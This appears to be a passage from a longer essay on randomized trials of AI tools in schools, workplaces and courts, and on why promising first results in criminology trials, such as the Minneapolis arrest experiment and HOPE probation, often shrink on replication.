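*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain from personalizing practice problems in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same chatbot, which withheld answers until the student had made an effort. Random assignment determined only how the practice problems were chosen. The control group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm estimated each student's skill from their code and chats, then picked the difficulty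 of the next problem. The primary outcome was a written exam taken without devices.

Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students in the algorithm group spent more time on them and made more attempts. The trial cannot show whether that extra effort caused their higher scores, because it did not randomize effort. It also cannot show whether the chatbot helped, since both groups had it. The analysis left out 277 of the 1,047 students, including some who dropped out and some flagged for cheating, though dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

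Chung and colleagues say the gain equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. That conversion divides the gain of 0.15 standard deviations by the 0.2 to 0.3 that students in strong school systems gain in a year. The 0.15 comes from an exam on one short course and the yearly figures come from broader measures of learning, so the conversion probably overstates the effect.

*One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in math already had a daily remedial session, and randomly assigned groups spent it on Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo was set to coach students rather than give answers. Math achievement rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student up two or three percentiles. These gains resemble those from Khan Academy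 practice without AI, so the trial supports using the exercises and tutor together but gives little reason to think that the AI was responsible.

An AI tutor at the University of Maryland seems to have harmed students' learning. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. A fall of 0.37 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated loss in grades was 0.29, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. With only 30 instructors, one who graded unusually hard could shift the result. The drop in activity could be harmless, since a student who gets an explanation from the tutor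 has less reason to look for it on the course website, but the lower grades make that less likely.

AI tools for teachers can affect students who never use them. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth report a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a Turkish chain of private schools. They randomly gave some of the teachers an assistant built on ChatGPT, which the teachers mostly used over ten weeks in 2025 to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations among these teachers' students. Average test scores did not change, but scores fell among students of teachers whose classes had previously done poorly. Outside examiners ran the tests, so teachers' grading could not have affected the scores. Teachers in the control group could use any other AI, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student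 Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. The trial therefore compared this assistant with whatever teachers would have used anyway, rather than with teaching without AI.

### Offices

Companies can run trials cheaply because their software already records what employees do. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The interval is wide even in the combined data because developers' output varies greatly from week to week and none of the three experiments was precise alone.

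Cui's experiments counted each pull request, a batch of changes that a developer submits for review, as a completed task. Pull requests vary in size, and a developer with an assistant might split the same work into more of them. The count also doesn't measure whether the software was more useful. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, timed experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that they took longer with AI. The assistants in Cui's experiments only completed code, whereas newer agents write and test whole programs, so the 26% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

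*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied a more general tool, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to email, documents and meetings. A lottery among 7,137 workers at 66 companies decided who got access, and the rest kept using the ordinary software. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks that workers did.

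Spending less time on email benefits workers who can then finish work earlier. The value to an employer depends on what people do with the saved time, which software logs measure poorly. The trial also assigned Copilot to individuals by lottery, and one person with Copilot cannot shorten a meeting that nine colleagues attend without it. Giving everyone the tool might therefore change work more than this trial could detect. It could also make things worse, for example if people used it to send each other more emails.

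### Courts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what conditions, such as paying cash bail. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools for these decisions, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The tools predict whether a person will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. Their accuracy does not show whether they improve judges' decisions, because a judge may ignore the score or may already have judged the risk the same way.

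In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment from a person's age and criminal record. The judge saw the score only in randomly chosen cases and made the final decision in every case. Researchers can assess the score's accuracy by comparing it with what people did after release, and can separately assess its effect by comparing the cases in which the judge saw it with those in which the judge did not.

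Judging whether the decisions were better is harder. When a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved without it, so researchers can't count the people who received bail unnecessarily. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can still use the lottery to estimate the change in that number. An invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows how.

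| | Judge does not see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no problems | 560 | 580 |
| Released without bail, missed court or committed a crime | 140 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Because of the lottery, each group contains about the same number of people who would cause no problems if released. The judge who saw the score released 20 more of them, so 20 fewer must have received bail unnecessarily. The number of releases that went wrong did not change, so the judge made 20 fewer mistakes in total. In general:

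*change in mistakes = change in releases that went wrong − change in releases without problems*

Both terms on the right are observable. The calculation assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision, and it gives equal weight to an unnecessary demand for bail and a release that goes wrong. Anyone who thinks one of these mistakes is worse can give it more weight.

*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that, in the real trial, showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards. Ben-Michael's team analyzed 1,891 cases and found no improvement in the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. They also estimated that the algorithm's decisions, had it decided alone, would generally have been worse than the judge's. The data give only a range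 for that comparison, because the outcome is unknown where the algorithm would have released someone but the judge set bail.

The trial randomized cases, so the same judge decided some cases with the score and others without it. That risks contamination, which Penda's researchers reduced by randomizing clinicians instead of patients, but a single county court has too few judges to randomize by judge.

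### Which outcomes moved

Across these settings, the results that changed most were usually those closest to the AI's own output.

| System | Close to the tool | Further from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI-supported mammography | More cancers found at screening | No detectable change in interval cancers, deaths not measured |
| GPT Base in math practice | Practice scores up 48% | Unaided exam scores down 17% |
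| Tutor CoPilot | Lesson quiz passes up 4 points | No detectable change in year-end test scores |
| Coding assistant | About 26% more pull requests | Value of the software not measured |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Two hours less email a week | No detectable change in the amount or mix of tasks |
| Pretrial risk score | Little change in the judge's decisions | Little change in arrested people's behavior |

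Part of the pattern is statistical. An effect shrinks at each step between the tool and the final result, and many other things influence that result. Wang and colleagues calculate that a full year of Tutor CoPilot might raise scores on the year-end test by 0.024 standard deviations. A simple trial would need about 27,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce that number and clustering would increase it, but either way a trial with 1,013 students had little chance of detecting the effect.

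In the Turkish trial, students with GPT Base did better in practice but worse on the exam, because the model did part of the work and they learned less. A larger trial would have measured that loss more precisely, but would not have turned it into a gain. The same reversal can happen wherever people learn a skill by doing the task, which is less of a concern with email.

In other cases, the advice has little effect on the decisions of the person who receives it. The judge in Dane County mostly decided as before, and Liu, Raji and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which employment caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programs for job seekers. Even when people use the advice, results may not improve on average. An AI business adviser, for example, had no detectable average effect on the profits of Kenyan entrepreneurs.

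Distant outcomes do sometimes improve. The Taipei students did better on an exam they took without any AI. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomized trial of an advising program that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Both interventions ran for months or years and changed what students did throughout. Because the Georgia State program combined data analysis with advisers, its success is weak evidence of what the analysis would have achieved alone.

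## What happened when criminology repeated its most famous trial?

Most of the AI findings described so far come from one trial each, and nobody knows how many a second trial would confirm. In criminology's most famous trial, police in Minneapolis used a lottery in 1981 and 1982 to decide whether to arrest people suspected of minor assaults at home. Fewer of the arrested suspects reoffended, and police departments across the United States changed their policies. Researchers then repeated the experiment in five other places and got conflicting results.

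### The Minneapolis experiment

In the 1970s, American police rarely arrested anyone for a minor domestic assault. Many psychologists wanted officers to mediate, while many women's groups wanted them to treat the assault as a crime. In 1978 Minnesota began allowing officers to make an arrest for an assault they had not seen, if they had good reason to believe it had happened in the past four hours. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) describes how the city's police and the Police Foundation, a research organization, used this discretion to compare three responses: arresting the suspect, sending the suspect away for eight hours, and giving the couple advice, which could include mediation.

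Each officer carried a pad of report forms in three colors, one for each response. A lottery had set the order of the forms, and the officer used the response that matched the color of the top one. The experiment produced 314 cases. For six months after each case, researchers checked police records for repeat offenses and tried to interview the victim every two weeks. The percentages below include some statistical adjustments.

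| Suspects who reoffended within six months | Arrest | Advice | Sent away |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to police records | 10% | 19% | 24% |
| According to victims | 19% | 37% | 33% |

Accounts of the experiment disagree about the size of this effect. *Published Findings from the Spouse Assault Replication Program* (Garner, Fagan and Maxwell, 1995) combines the two alternatives to arrest and compares 10% with 21% in police records, a cut of about half. *The Preventive Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* (Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, 2002) gives the rates as 14% and 21%, a cut of a third. It also correctly describes 21% as 50% higher than 14%, which is easy to misread as a cut of 50%.

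The 10% probably describes the 92 suspects whom the lottery assigned to arrest, and the 14% the 136 whom officers actually arrested, including 45 assigned to advice or separation. The totals match, since 10% of 92 plus 21% of the other 222 suspects is about 56 reoffenders, as is 14% of 136 plus 21% of the other 178. The rules let officers override the lottery if, for example, a suspect tried to attack them, so the extra 45 were probably more aggressive than average. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps the lottery's groups, so "half" is the better summary of this trial.

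The pads created a more serious problem. An officer could see the top form before deciding whether a case belonged in the experiment. If the assigned response was to send the suspect away but the suspect seemed dangerous, the officer could make an arrest and never report the case to the researchers. Choices like that would have left milder suspects in the comparison groups and made arrest look less effective than it was. Other choices could have had the opposite effect. Sherman and Berk saw little reason to think that officers had selected cases this way, but they could not check. Their plan to send observers on patrol failed because eligible cases were so rare.

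### Policy changed before the replications

Sherman and Berk thought it premature for legislatures to require arrest in every case. They warned that arrest might make some suspects worse, and that Minneapolis was unusual in jailing most arrested suspects overnight. They also suspected that frequent interviews with victims might have deterred some suspects. Yet they concluded from this study alone that police should probably make an arrest in most minor cases. In *Police Responses to Domestic Assault*, their summary of the preliminary results, they had argued that policy "cannot always wait for perfect information."

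Lawrence Sherman also worked to publicize the result. Sherman and Cohn's *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy* recounts that he gave the preliminary findings to the *New York Times* in 1983 and released the final ones on a holiday weekend in 1984 because there would be less competing news. More than 300 newspapers carried the story. Sherman and Cohn also surveyed 117 big-city police departments. The share that preferred arrest for minor domestic assaults rose from 10% in 1984 to 43% in 1986.

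The experiment was one of several causes. A federal task force had recommended arrest, citing the Minneapolis results, and the movement against family violence was growing. Among respondents who had heard of the experiment by 1986, 45% said it had influenced their department's policy. Many states went further than Sherman and Berk had advised and made arrest mandatory. Sherman and Harris (2015) say these laws were based partly on the Minneapolis result.

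No results from a randomized replication were available yet. *Does Arrest Really Deter Wife Battery?* (Berk and Newton, 1985) had tried to reproduce the finding with existing records of 783 incidents, but arrests in those cases had not been randomly assigned. The legal scholar Richard Lempert argued that publicity should have waited for replication, as he believed it would for a new cancer drug. Sherman and Cohn replied that they could find no such rule in medicine, and that publicity helps to bring about replications. The second point has some merit, since the government was funding new experiments by 1986, but departments that had already changed their policies would have to wait years to learn whether the result held elsewhere.

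### Five replications with different designs

The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, had paid for the Minneapolis experiment. It then funded the Spouse Assault Replication Program, spending about $750,000 on each site. Teams in Omaha, Charlotte, Milwaukee, Dade County and Colorado Springs finished their experiments, but a sixth team in Atlanta did not.

The new experiments corrected the flaw in the Minneapolis trial by requiring officers to decide whether a case was eligible before they learned its assignment. In Milwaukee, according to *Milwaukee Domestic Violence Experiment, 1987-1989*, patrol officers screened each case and then called headquarters.

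The teams could otherwise design their own studies. Dade County took only married or formerly married couples for most of its experiment, while Milwaukee included fights between siblings. Charlotte's alternatives to arrest included a citation to appear in court, and Colorado Springs offered counseling and protection orders. Milwaukee compared short and long detention. The share of suspects assigned to arrest by lottery was about two-thirds in Milwaukee, half in Dade County, a third in Omaha and Charlotte, and a quarter in Colorado Springs.

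Garner and colleagues collected the published results. Each pair of percentages below gives the reoffending rate among suspects assigned to arrest, followed by the rate among the other suspects.

| Site | Police records | Victim interviews | What the original team concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha | 17.4% v 16.3% | 37.7% v 41.8% | Arrest neither helped nor hurt victims |
| Charlotte | 18.2% v 15.6% | 58.9% v 62.8% | No evidence that arrest deterred better |
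| Milwaukee | 25.8% v 25.2% | 32.4% v 31.0% | Some early deterrence, some later escalation |
| Dade County | 19.1% v 20.6% | 25.1% v 39.0% | Deterrence in interviews, none in records |
| Colorado Springs | 19.2% v 19.3% | Rates not published | Deterrence in interviews, none in records |

Of the pairs of rates in the table, only the pair from Dade County's interviews had a statistically significant difference. The Colorado Springs team estimated from interviews that the odds of reoffending were about 35% lower with arrest.

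The Omaha researchers ran a separate experiment with suspects who had left before the police arrived. Those randomly assigned an arrest warrant reoffended less often. A warrant is a different intervention from an arrest at the scene, because a suspect with a warrant outstanding may behave well to avoid attention.

Sherman, who also led the Milwaukee experiment, later wrote that arrest had increased domestic violence in Omaha, Charlotte and Milwaukee. Garner and colleagues point out that the Omaha and Charlotte teams had not drawn that conclusion. The increase in Omaha's police records was tiny. Nineteen of 109 suspects assigned to arrest reoffended, and with one fewer the two rates would have been almost equal. Sherman described the direction of the differences, while the original teams said that chance could explain them. Other researchers repeated his version, which became the common account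 of the replications' findings. *Does Arrest Deter Domestic Violence?* (Schmidt and Sherman, 1993) reached a milder conclusion, that recent studies did not clearly show that arrest policies controlled repeat assaults.

The table's rows are also hard to compare. Charlotte's police figures include only new arrests, while Dade County's include every later offense against the victim. The Minneapolis experiment had counted threats and property damage as well as violence, and no replication published that measure analyzed in the same way. The two Penda studies of AI Consult are hard to compare for the same reason, since their main outcomes differed.

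### One analysis of 4,032 incidents

The funders had required every site to collect some of the same information so that researchers could later pool the individual records. Maxwell, Garner and Fagan (2001), in *The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence*, did this for 4,032 incidents in which a man had assaulted his current or former female partner. They used the same definition of reoffending for every site and analyzed suspects in the groups the lottery had assigned them to. Officers had departed from the lottery in fewer than 7% of cases.

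In interviews, victims reported new aggression by 36% of suspects assigned to arrest and 48% of the others, after adjustment. They also reported about 30% fewer incidents per suspect in the arrest group. Both differences were statistically significant. Police records showed reductions of only 4% to 10%, none of them significant, depending on whether the measure was the share of suspects who reoffended, the number of offenses or the time until the first one.

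The adjustments matter a great deal. In the raw police records, 25.7% of suspects assigned to arrest reoffended within six months, compared with 21.1% of the rest. In the raw interview data, the rates were 42.9% and 42.3%. The raw totals are misleading because, as in the Penda trial, the groups were spread unevenly across places. Milwaukee, whose suspects had unusually high unemployment, supplied 37% of the suspects assigned to arrest but only 13% of the others.

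The published rates in the table provide a rough check on the pooled analysis without a statistical model of suspects' characteristics. Comparing suspects within each site and then combining the five sites gives odds of reoffending in police records about 1% higher with arrest, effectively no difference. In interviews, the odds are about 15% lower with arrest across the four sites with published rates, and including Colorado Springs would make the reduction larger. These results support the pooled analysis, which found an effect in interviews and little or none in police records.

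It also suggests that the gap between 36% and 48% may be too wide. Maxwell and colleagues measured the effect with odds ratios and reported that arrest reduced the share of victims with new incidents by 25%. If the 25% was a reduction in the odds, a rate of 48% would fall to about 41%, not 36%.

The researchers found no significant variation between sites in the effect of arrest. In their 2001 report, they called the benefit about equal in all five, which is a stronger claim than the test can support. Some sites were small, and detecting a difference between two effects takes far more data than detecting one effect. The published interview results ranged from a 14-point reduction in Dade County to a slight increase in Milwaukee.

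### Why victims and police records disagreed

The 3,147 interviewed victims described more than 9,000 incidents, while police records contained 1,387 involving the same victims. Police can record only the incidents they learn about, and they seldom write down verbal threats, which the interviews counted. Maxwell and colleagues therefore preferred the interviews as a measure of victims' safety.

But the incidents missing from police records don't by themselves explain why arrest seemed to have a smaller effect there. Suppose arrest prevents a quarter of all incidents and police hear about one in six, whether or not they made an arrest the first time. Recorded incidents would also fall by a quarter, though the smaller numbers would make the estimate less precise. Police records would understate a real benefit only if arrest changed how often incidents reach the police, or if the two measures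 covered different kinds of behavior.

A woman who saw the police take her first call seriously might be more willing to call again, which would add recorded offenses to the arrest group. Arrest might also stop threats more than assaults, which would show up mainly in interviews. The interviews may also exaggerate the benefit, if a victim whose partner went to jail became less willing to tell a stranger about new violence. Maxwell's team cite a study of Dade County's data in which arrest was unrelated to whether victims reported later incidents to the police. That counts against the idea that arrest made victims more willing to call, but it doesn't show whether victims were equally open with interviewers.

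The difference also does not seem to come from which victims agreed to be interviewed. When the researchers limited the police data to suspects whose victims had given at least one interview, the reduction in the odds of reoffending was still only 7% and not statistically significant.

### What failed to replicate

According to Garner and colleagues, the four largest replications each had a better than 80% chance of detecting, in police data, a reduction in reoffending as large as the one in Minneapolis, and none did. A rough calculation from the pooled sample suggests that arrest plausibly changed the odds of reoffending by somewhere between a decrease of about a fifth and an increase of about a tenth. That rules out a halving but allows for a modest benefit. Interviews in Dade County showed a reduction of about a third, close to the original result, but those in Milwaukee, which had the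 most interviews in the table, showed no benefit.

The direction of the effect replicated better. In *The Specific Deterrent Effects of Criminal Sanctions for Intimate Partner Violence*, Garner, Maxwell and Lee (2021) tally 35 published tests from Minneapolis, the five replications and Omaha's warrant experiment. Twenty-five pointed toward less reoffending after arrest, and eight of those were statistically significant. The other ten pointed toward more reoffending, but none was significant. This is weaker support than 35 separate trials would give, because many of the tests use the same suspects and some come from the original Minneapolis trial.

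The 2021 meta-analysis statistically combines the results of 57 studies, but its calculations cover only what happens after arrest. It reports a marginal deterrent effect from prosecution, no deterrent effect from conviction, and a large increase in reoffending among offenders sent to jail or prison. Courts tend to imprison the people they consider most dangerous, so some of that increase may be because those people were already more likely to reoffend. The results therefore give little reason to expect harsher penalties to reduce reoffending beyond whatever arrest achieves.

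The certainty with which the Minneapolis result became policy held up least, and the original data had never justified it. A later reanalysis that counted only new violence in police records found it for six of the 93 suspects assigned to arrest and 35 of the 237 others. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from almost nothing to about 80%, so the data were always compatible with a small benefit. Policymakers adopted arrest because of an estimate in the middle of that range, but the replications suggest that the true effect is nearer the bottom.

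The later findings had much less influence than the first one. Maxwell's team wrote in 2002 that they knew of no jurisdiction that had revised its policy because of the doubts the replications raised. Between 1994 and 1996, Congress had provided nearly $120 million for a program to encourage arrest. Continuing to favor arrest was defensible, since the pooled interviews supported it and arrest can protect a victim immediately, whatever happens later. Requiring it in every case was harder to justify. Researchers disputed whether arrest provoked unemployed suspects while deterring employed ones, and a 23-year follow-up in Milwaukee raised questions about victims' deaths. Most suspects had no further recorded offense against the same victim, whether or not they were assigned to arrest, while 8% of the interviewed victims suffered more than 82% of all the incidents reported in interviews. Maxwell's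 team warned that arresting every suspect could take police time away from the victims in most danger.

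## Why do promising first results so often shrink?

The effect of arrest in Minneapolis shrank when researchers tested it elsewhere, and Stevenson argues that this is typical. In her 2023 survey of more than fifty years of randomized trials in criminal justice, she concludes that most programs have little or no lasting effect and that the few successes are rarely repeated in other places. If the same is true of AI systems, a second trial will probably find a smaller effect than the first.

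Sociologists had reached similar conclusions before. In 1974 Robert Martinson became famous for the view that "nothing works" in prisoner rehabilitation, though he later retreated from it. In 1987 Peter Rossi proposed an "Iron Law of Evaluation", which says that evaluators of large social programs should expect, on average, to find a net effect of zero. Under another of his laws, the "Zinc Law", only programs that are likely to fail get evaluated, because nobody pays to test a program whose success is obvious. If so, the programs that get tested are less effective on average than programs in general.

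### Fifty years of trials

Stevenson starts from Farrington and Welsh's 2006 review of 122 trials, each with at least 100 participants. Only 29 (24%) found a statistically significant improvement. 77 found a difference in the hoped-for direction, which she calls only slightly better than a coin flip.

The count is more encouraging than it looks. If none of the programs had worked, chance would have produced about three significant improvements, not 29. Many of the trials were also too small to detect a modest benefit. Stevenson considers the case where each trial had only a 40% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect. Slightly more than half the programs would then have had to work to produce about 29 successes. With the 80% chance that researchers usually aim for, about a quarter would have had to work. Both estimates are too high if, as Stevenson suspects, many failures never reached the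 review.

Her evidence on programs that researchers have tested repeatedly is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on single small trials.

| Program | What randomized trials found, according to Stevenson |
|---|---|
| Extra police in crime hot spots | Small fall in reported crime there, less consistent evidence on wider and long-term effects |
| Body-worn cameras | No clear change in officers' use of force or in assaults on officers |
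| Intensive probation | No less crime than under lighter supervision |
| Drug courts | Small effects that were not significant |
| Temporary jobs for people leaving prison | No gain in regular employment, no significant fall in reoffending |
| Summer jobs for teenagers | Less involvement with the justice system in several cities, no average gain in later pay or schooling |

Stevenson attributes this to social forces that tend to return people to the path they were already on. A job program may give someone three months of work, but whatever made it hard for them to find a job is still there afterwards. She exempts medicine and direct effects such as feeding hungry people. Her explanation applies best to programs that are supposed to work through a long chain of consequences. In the AI trials described earlier, effects were also smaller on outcomes further removed from the tool.

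### What the critics accepted and what they disputed

In 2024 the magazine Vital City and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked more than a dozen researchers, officials and journalists to respond. According to Vital City's *Editors’ Note*, they reached no consensus on how to read the evidence.

Several commentators accepted Stevenson's main claim but thought it unsurprising. Sherry Glied, in Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, points out that regulators eventually approve fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics investigate in preclinical work. People have been trying to reduce crime for centuries, so the remaining improvements are probably small, and detecting small improvements takes very large studies. For example, research on health insurance had generally found no effect on deaths until two studies, one with more than 4 million people and the other with nearly 9 million,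 found that insurance saved lives. Aaron Chalfin argues in Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?* that a 5% or 10% improvement is worth having even if it transforms nobody's life. He also thinks Stevenson underrates some consistent successes, such as hot spots policing, street lighting and the repair of derelict lots.

Nancy La Vigne, then director of the National Institute of Justice, blames neglected implementation. In Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation*, she gives the example of a prison work program that seems to fail because lockdowns and poor transport keep prisoners from reaching their jobs. Evaluators who measured only reoffending would wrongly conclude that the idea behind the program was bad. Implementation may also explain why the effects of Becoming a Man, a Chicago program that teaches teenagers to slow down before reacting, faded. In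 Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO*, Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig say that two trials found 45–50% fewer arrests for violent crime. Effects in later groups of students were close to zero, possibly because the program had grown and could not find enough skilled counselors. They stress that the later estimates are very uncertain.

The measurements may also be at fault. *Data In, Garbage Out*, a journalist's article in Vital City, argues that trials miss effects that nobody planned to measure. That is true, but a program that didn't reduce reoffending still failed if that was its stated purpose. *Causal Research*, also in Vital City, makes the more useful point that each replication compares the program with whatever the new place was already doing. If ordinary services there are better than at the original site, the same program will add less.

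Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* offers counterexamples, including text messages that remind people of court dates, and cites newsletters that listed dozens of recent trials with positive results. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so it can show that some programs work but not how often they do. The essay also notes that negative findings can be valuable. Trials helped end many "Scared Straight" programs, which took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime but increased delinquency.

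### HOPE in Hawaii and in four other places

People on probation serve their sentence outside prison, under rules such as staying off drugs and meeting a probation officer. In Hawaii, as elsewhere, officers often didn't report violations because each report took hours. When they finally reported someone, that person could go to prison for months or years.

Steven Alm, a judge on the island of Oahu, tried the opposite approach in 2004. His program, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), punished every violation quickly but mildly. Alm first warned probationers of this in open court. They then phoned a hotline every weekday morning to find out whether they had a drug test that day. At first, they had about six tests a month. Anyone who failed went straight to jail, typically for a few days. Officers reported violations on a two-page form, and most hearings took place within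 72 hours. The court required drug treatment only for people who kept failing.

According to Pew, a nonprofit research organization, researchers tested HOPE in a randomized trial of about 500 probationers, 163 of whom stayed on ordinary probation. Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE* reports that after one year, the rate of positive drug tests was 13% with HOPE and 46% without it. It also reports that judges sentenced the HOPE group to an average of 138 days behind bars, compared with 267 for those on ordinary probation.

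By January 2015, 28 states had HOPE or similar programs, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews social program trials. A larger trial, funded by the National Institute of Justice, had begun in 2012 in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Its 1,504 participants agreed to take part before anyone scratched off the label that hid their assignment, so officers could not choose cases based on the assignment, as they could in Minneapolis. The institute's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) summarizes the results. The two trials may have counted missed appointments differently.

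| Outcome | Hawaii: HOPE v ordinary probation | Four sites: HOPE v ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests | 21% v 47% | 40% v 44% |
| Probation revocations | 7% v 15% | 25% v 22% |
| Missed appointments | 9% v 23% | 30% v 44% |

The rate of new convictions at the four sites was also similar with HOPE (28%) and without it (26%). HOPE still got more people to their appointments, but it did not detectably reduce arrests.

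Chance alone doesn't explain the difference between the trials well. A rough calculation gives a plausible fall in arrests of 17 to 35 percentage points in Hawaii. For the four sites together, the plausible range is from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1. These ranges don't overlap, so the program or its surroundings probably differed.

Poor implementation does not seem to fully explain why promising first results shrink. According to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's guide to tested programs, the evaluators scored each site on 11 elements of HOPE. Every site reached 60% of the standard on at least nine elements, and 80% on at least half of them. But some sites did not hold hearings quickly or focus on higher-risk people. *The Implementation of the honest opportunity probation with enforcement demonstration field experiment* (2021) concludes that the sites implemented HOPE well but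 the model was ineffective. *HOPE Probation*, a defense of the program, replies that the evaluators misunderstood the program and confused it with looser imitations.

Hawaii may have had unusually good staff. In the first trial's report, *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, Hawken and Kleiman (2009) found similar results under different judges and concluded that HOPE did not depend on Alm's personality. But they warned that other places might not carry out the program as well. All of Hawaii's probation officers had master's degrees in social work and training in counseling methods.

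Alm also took part in a later experiment on Oahu, this time with people awaiting trial. Stevenson counts it as another failure to repeat the original success, since total arrests and days in jail did not differ between the groups. That seems a little harsh, because arrests involving a new criminal charge were 41% lower with HOPE, close to the 55% fall in arrests in the first trial. HOPE may work on Oahu but do little elsewhere.

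### A small trial can succeed only by exaggerating

Results can also shrink when a program works equally well everywhere. Suppose one truly cuts reoffending from 20% to 18%, and researchers test it on 300 people, 150 in each group. That is about the size of the Minneapolis arrest experiment. Using the average of the two rates, 19%, the smallest difference that reaches statistical significance is:

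*1.96 × √(2 × 0.19 × 0.81 / 150) = 0.089, or 8.9 percentage points*

The true difference is 2 points, so any trial of this size that reports a significant benefit must overstate it more than fourfold. The researchers need not have done anything wrong. Their result reached significance only because chance inflated the estimate.

If 100 teams ran this same trial, about six would find a significant benefit and one would find significant harm. The six would report an average fall of about 11 points, which would suggest that the program cuts reoffending by half. If a city reads one of those reports and repeats the trial, its most likely result is a fall of about 2 points that isn't significant. People will then say that the program failed to replicate, although its true effect hasn't changed.

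Larger trials mostly avoid this. With 6,000 people in each group, a difference of only 1.4 points is significant, and successful trials would overstate the effect by about an eighth on average. But small trials are common. Stevenson cites a review of economics research that estimated nearly 80% of reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two.

### Trials that nobody publishes

The exaggeration does the most damage when trials without significant results go unpublished. Stevenson cites an estimate that significant results are more than 30 times as likely to be published as others. If 100 trials tested a program that does nothing, about five would be significant by chance. If journals published all five and one in 30 of the rest, readers would find about eight trials, five of them significant. About half of the significant ones would appear to show harm, but a researcher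 who hoped for a benefit might be slow to write those up.

Researchers can also turn a null result into a significant one by trying different analyses. In an anonymous survey of quantitative criminologists, 39% said they had changed an analysis after the first version was not significant, and 43% said they had failed to report null results. Registering a plan in advance helps, but only if researchers follow it. Studies that depart from their registered plans report larger effects.

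The filter is probably weaker for randomized trials than for other research. Vital City's *Causal Research* argues that trials are expensive and funders nearly always demand a report, so there are unlikely to be 19 hidden failures for every success. Stevenson largely agrees, and chose to survey randomized trials partly for this reason. The 2006 review included 93 trials that found no significant improvement, which shows that many disappointing results are reported.

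### When developers test their own programs

Multisystemic Therapy works with young offenders, their families and their friends. The therapy's creator ran its first trial and three others, and all four found large reductions in reoffending. A later analysis of 15 trials found a small average effect, which fell close to zero after adjustment for unpublished studies.

In *The impact of program developers as evaluators on criminal recidivism* (2005), Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan looked for the same pattern across 300 randomized trials. Evaluators who had strongly influenced a program's design or delivery reported substantially larger effects than outside evaluators did.

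The criminologist Manuel Eisner offered two explanations for developers' better results in *No effects in independent prevention trials* (2009). On what he called the cynical view, developers have money, reputation or beliefs at stake, and so make choices that favor their program, perhaps without noticing. The alternative is that developers train staff well and make sure the program runs as designed. David Olds, who developed a well-known program of nurse visits to new mothers, defended developers who combine commitment with strict methods. Lawrence Sherman and Heather Strang objected that Eisner had considered only bias in a program's favor, when an outside evaluator may also gain from finding that a popular program fails.

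Under either explanation, a buyer should expect a smaller benefit than the developer found. If developers' trials are biased, the benefit was never as large as they reported. If developers run their programs better than others do, the benefit was real, but an organization without their help may not get it. Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by having outsiders evaluate a program that its developers deliver, which removes the evaluator's stake in the result while keeping the good implementation.

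That separation makes it harder for evaluators to help improve a program. La Vigne wants them to work closely with program staff and tell them during the trial what needs fixing. This should improve implementation, but it also gives evaluators a stake in the program's success.

### Trials that AI vendors run or pay for

Small trials of AI are prone to exaggerating effects, regardless of who funds them. Even combined, the three coding-assistant experiments were too imprecise for a gain below about 20% to be statistically significant. If the assistants really raised output by 10%, any significant estimate of the gain would have been at least double the true figure. Similarly, in the second Penda trial in Kenya, the odds of treatment failure would have had to fall by about 29% to reach significance. Software companies can avoid this problem by including many thousands of users when the outcome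 is something like time spent on email, but this is harder when the outcome is patients' health or students' exam results.

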